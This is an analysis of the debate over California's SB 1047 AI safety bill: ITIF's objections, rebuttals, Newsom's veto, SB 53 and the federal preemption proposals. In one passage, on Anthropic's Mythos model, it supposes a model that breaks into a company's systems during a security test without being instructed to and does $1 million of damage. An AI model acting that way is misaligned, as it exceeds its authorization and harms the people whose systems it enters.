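Brookings listed claims that the bill would burden startups and academics as misrepresentations of the bill. Most of its examples were, but Andreessen Horowitz's August statement that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" was not a misrepresentation. The bill's text at the time, dated July 3, set a FLOP threshold for fine-tuners but no minimum cost. Reaching that threshold would have cost about $30 million at the prices used above, so small startups were not yet in danger, but the cost would have fallen as computing became cheaper. An amendment added the $10 million minimum two weeks after the firm's statement.

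### The Frontier Model Division and cloud customers

The June letter's signatories said the Frontier Model Division would investigate companies' finances to make sure they were not secretly training covered models. Neither the February text nor the privacy committee's June summary of the bill gave the Division power to inspect companies' accounts. The claim was a prediction about how the agency would behave, and some agencies do expand their role.

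Their complaint about fees had a firmer basis, because the Division could charge developers for its work, up to its reasonable costs. In May, Mowshowitz called such fees standard but was open to waiving them for small businesses.

The August amendments removed the Division from the bill, and the official summary of the final text mentions no fees. This addressed the signatories' objection but had a drawback for the bill's supporters. Mowshowitz had wanted the state to employ people who understood advanced models, and he listed the loss of that expertise among the reasonable complaints that the bill had become too weak.

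Omaar also objected that data centers would have to monitor customers and install "a series of kill switches". The bill did require this, but more narrowly than her reference to customers training "foundation models" suggests. The requirement applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take nearly 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26. It also applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator then had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and internet addresses, ask whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records of these checks for seven years.

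The final text kept this rule almost unchanged, with initial fines of up to $50,000. Mowshowitz considered it cheap and necessary, though he had some sympathy for the view that it belonged in a separate bill. A neighboring clause required cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices. ITIF never mentioned that clause, but Mowshowitz thought it would distort the market and welcomed its removal in August.

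### Audits and relocation

The signatories called compliance "expensive and time-consuming" but gave no figure. In August, Mowshowitz forecast that audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of a developer's spending on training compute. He relied partly on a prediction market, where bettors gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. He described the market as "very lightly traded", so the number reflects few people's opinions.

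Mowshowitz's forecast also leaves less margin than he implied. One $500,000 audit would equal 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million model. But the bill required an audit every year, and he assumed that models stay in use for a few years. Three audits at that price would equal 1.5 percent. His forecast holds if audits cost well below $500,000 or the model costs more, and even 1.5 percent would hardly deter a company that could afford the training. The August amendments made the bill less demanding in most respects but brought this expense forward from 2028 to 2026.

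Audits were only part of the cost. In May Mowshowitz had acknowledged that developers would also pay for lawyers, paperwork and some defensive box-ticking. He expected the safety work itself to cost more, but thought companies should already be doing most of it. Companies that were not doing it would still have to pay for it.

Omaar warned that the bill might push AI companies to other states or abroad. The June letter added that California had a budget deficit and depended heavily on taxing capital gains, so losing even a few startups could hurt the state's finances. But a startup that never spent $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on fine-tuning one, had no safety duties to avoid by leaving. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the bill could harm such companies if it led Meta to withhold a model they needed. He argued that moving would not help them, because no model can be "open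 in Texas and closed in California".

The final text defined a developer by the training it carried out and did not say where the training had to happen, so a large developer that left California but still sold its model to Californians might have remained subject to the law, though a court could have disagreed. In May Mowshowitz conceded that if moving did exempt companies, a few smaller ones might eventually leave to release models that they could not make safe enough for California. He doubted that any would leave soon, since they already put up with the state's taxes, and in August he offered to bet against an exodus of startups. Omaar and the signatories named no company that planned to leave.

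## Evidence of catastrophic risk, and state or federal law

Most of ITIF's objections concerned how the bill would work in practice. The amendments did not resolve two broader objections, that too little evidence supported the bill's safety measures and that no single state should regulate frontier AI.

### Whether the risks were speculative

ITIF said less about the evidence of catastrophic risk than many other opponents. In February Omaar described the bill as an attempt to make developers guard against "existential threats", either from AI systems going rogue or from people using them to build weapons or attack infrastructure. She didn't argue that these threats were unreal, but her phrase exaggerated the bill's scope, since the bill also covered a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage without threatening anybody's survival.

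In the June letter, *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, Castro and the other signatories attacked the "precautionary principle", the idea of restricting a technology until someone shows it to be safe, but did not discuss how likely a catastrophe was. After the veto, Castro said the bill's measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation" and seemed disconnected from the safety debate in industry and academia. Here too, he criticized the measures more than the fears behind them. In its known 2024 statements on the bill, ITIF did not attribute the bill to doom scenarios.

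In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent in August, eight organizations called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That research has little bearing on whether a person could use a model's existing skills to attack a power grid. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Lofgren argued that the bill favored "hypothetical existential risks" over demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

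In his reply to Lofgren, posted by SafeSecureAI, Wiener complained that some opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about "Terminator" scenarios. He wrote that, whatever one thought of those scenarios, the bill was about threats such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their models, and that NIST advised developers to test for them. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These warnings were informed, but they did not show that a model had already given anyone that ability.

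Mowshowitz argued in his August guide that a cyber incident costing $500 million was "a deeply non-imaginary thing to worry about". He mentioned the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, apparently costing more than that. The example shows that losses on this scale happen, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI model would cause one. Mowshowitz accepted that someone who thought the risks small and unlikely enough could reasonably oppose the bill, but he maintained that the risks weren't imaginary.

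Mowshowitz acknowledged that fear of human extinction motivated some of the people who helped write SB 1047, but considered this irrelevant to whether it was a good bill. He compared it with AB 3211, another California bill, which he thought would do far more harm. AB 3211 had caused no uproar until Dean Ball drew attention to it, and Mowshowitz thought this was because it aimed to stop deepfakes. His argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to ITIF, because neither Omaar nor Castro attacked the motives of SB 1047's supporters.

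Evidence of danger also answers only part of Castro's charge, because the charge was about the measures. Lofgren had made the case more fully, writing that safety standards, benchmarks and evaluations were so underdeveloped that developers could not confirm with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm. Wiener replied that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on managing such risks, and that the largest developers had already promised safety testing to the White House and at a meeting in Seoul. He argued that legislators would never act if they waited for completely clear standards.

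Castro had a point, because neither Wiener nor Mowshowitz showed that written protocols and audits prevent disasters. But Mowshowitz saw the bill mainly as a transparency measure, and requiring companies to publish their plans and test results would produce some of the evidence Castro found missing. Castro's claim that the bill's measures were disconnected from industry discussions is harder to accept, since the measures built on the companies' own promises and Anthropic had shaped the last amendments.

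Later events have made the risks look less speculative. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability in cyber operations. That ability alone is still far from a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. If a model broke into a company's systems during a security test without being told to and did $1 million of damage, the incident would support the concern about models acting with little human oversight, but the damage would be far below the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer would have had to report the break-in to the state as a safety incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

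### The case for federal rules

Omaar wanted national standards that would stop states from setting their own. She wrote that Wiener was wrong to suggest federal action was unlikely, and pointed to the Commerce Department's work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The department had set up an AI Safety Institute, and NIST, one of its agencies, was asking companies, academics and civil society how to develop safety standards. The June letter's signatories added that the bill was inconsistent with the approach of a bipartisan Senate working group. In September Castro warned that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would tie up American companies while Chinese competitors advanced.

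Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better in principle, but he saw no realistic prospect that Congress would pass anything similar soon. If it did, he said, the federal law would supersede California's. He also welcomed the possibility that other states would copy SB 1047, because companies could do most of the compliance work once for all of them. This addresses the concern about a patchwork of state laws only if those laws closely match SB 1047.

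Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He wrote that California had legislated on data privacy and net neutrality while Congress had not. He exaggerated Congress's inaction a little. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had reminded him that the committee wrote the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, though that law organized federal research and put no safety duties on AI companies.

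The federal work that Omaar cited proved fragile. In August 2024 Mowshowitz put the chance that Biden's order would be gone within a few months at about 50 percent. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST kept working on AI, but its guidance was voluntary and could not override state law. Omaar's proposal needed an act of Congress to do that. Congress had still not passed one by early December 2026, so Wiener and Mowshowitz were right about how slowly it would move.

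### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that the bill used cost and computing power to determine which models to regulate. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and mentioned risk studies under way at the AI Safety Institute and in his own administration.

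Mowshowitz had answered the point about thresholds in August, writing that cost and computing power only determined which developers had to run tests, and that the tests themselves looked for dangerous capabilities. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, his comments on the veto message, he added that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. In a reply published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis.

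Newsom's worry about small models is a weak reason to veto SB 1047, since it is a reason to write a broader law. He was right that the bill's duties applied to large models even when their use was harmless, but those duties concerned only the risk of critical harm.

Newsom's reasons partly overlapped with ITIF's. Both he and Castro wanted more evidence, worried about innovation and preferred laws against specific harms. Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen such AI bills in the previous 30 days, and Castro praised the ones on deepfakes and digital likenesses. But California could pass both those laws and SB 1047. Wiener had sent Lofgren a list of nine other AI bills he supported that were moving through the legislature, several of them about deepfakes.

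Governor Newsom's main objection was that the bill ignored dangerous small models, which neither Omaar nor Castro had argued for ITIF in 2024. The June letter's objection about cheaper equivalent models was the closest, but it concerned fairness between companies. Newsom did not mention ITIF, and there is no known evidence that it influenced him. Castro made his remark about evidence in response to the veto, so he may have been echoing Newsom.

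Newsom and Castro disagreed about the role of the states. Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Castro called this "misguided" and warned that California "may not show the same restraint next time".

### SB 53

Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law relied on disclosure and left out SB 1047's rules on liability and shutdown. Omaar set out its provisions in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* in October 2025. The table compares them with those of SB 1047.

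| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with further duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Large developers publish a safety framework |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
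| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, with anonymous channels at large developers |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost for a first violation, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been ten times SB 53's. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, since the state can seek a fine for a missing report or a broken promise even if no harm has occurred.

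Omaar thought SB 53 had real merits. She called incident reporting "vital" because it lets regulators learn from failures after release, and described whistleblower protection as simple and effective. She also preferred the law's flexible approach to SB 1047, which she said would have required yearly audits "against rigid safety mandates". The audits were a real difference, but she overstated the contrast, because developers would have written their own safety plans under SB 1047 too. That bill's final text also contained all three things she now praised: published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. ITIF gave the bill no credit for them in 2024.

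Her criticisms of SB 53 had also moved closer to Newsom's criticisms of SB 1047. She wrote that SB 53's computing threshold missed smaller but capable models, and she suggested criteria based on capability. In February 2024 she had objected to SB 1047's capability clause, but on the grounds that its terms were undefined.

She wrote that even with these flaws, the law could have been a step forward if Congress had passed it. As a state law, she argued, it did more harm than good, because other states would copy the idea but change the details, as they had with privacy. She therefore thought no version of such a state law could help innovation nationally. She also argued that California could not control developers or users beyond its borders, so managing catastrophic risk required federal authority. With this argument she came close to conceding that the risks justify regulation, which ITIF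 had said little about in 2024.

Supporters of SB 53 described it as a temporary measure until Congress acted, since the law allows for federal preemption. Omaar replied that it would make a federal deal harder. She predicted that Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz would treat California's rules as the leftmost position in the negotiations and settle on something further from them.

The record since then is mixed. Other states did follow California, with Illinois passing a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But California's law did not stop a Republican and a Democrat from proposing federal rules on the same subjects. Estimates of the cost of a patchwork of state laws are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600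 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what safety rules for a few frontier developers would cost.

### Preemption since the veto

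In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. On December 11 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation said the next day that the order sent "the right message" on fragmented state laws.

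In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the center welcomed the request in ITIF's *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt state AI laws that conflict with them. The request and the proposed statement are not statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

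The main proposals in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, combined rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers with a three-year limit on state laws. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

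On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. It covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its enforcement provisions are much tougher than SB 1047's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for willful violations. The final text of SB 1047 contained no criminal penalties.

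On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would change the bill's preemption clause so that it overrides weaker state laws but leaves in force those that protect people more than the federal law. As of November 29 she had not released the full text, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. In early December 2026, no federal statute preempted SB 53.

ITIF still favors a national framework. Its latest known statement on the federal proposals, *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (June 5, 2026), gave the draft a qualified welcome but warned that it "Must Get the Details Right". ITIF has made no known comment on Trahan's proposed federal floor, which would leave in place the stricter state laws that Castro, now ITIF's president, in 2024 asked Congress to override.
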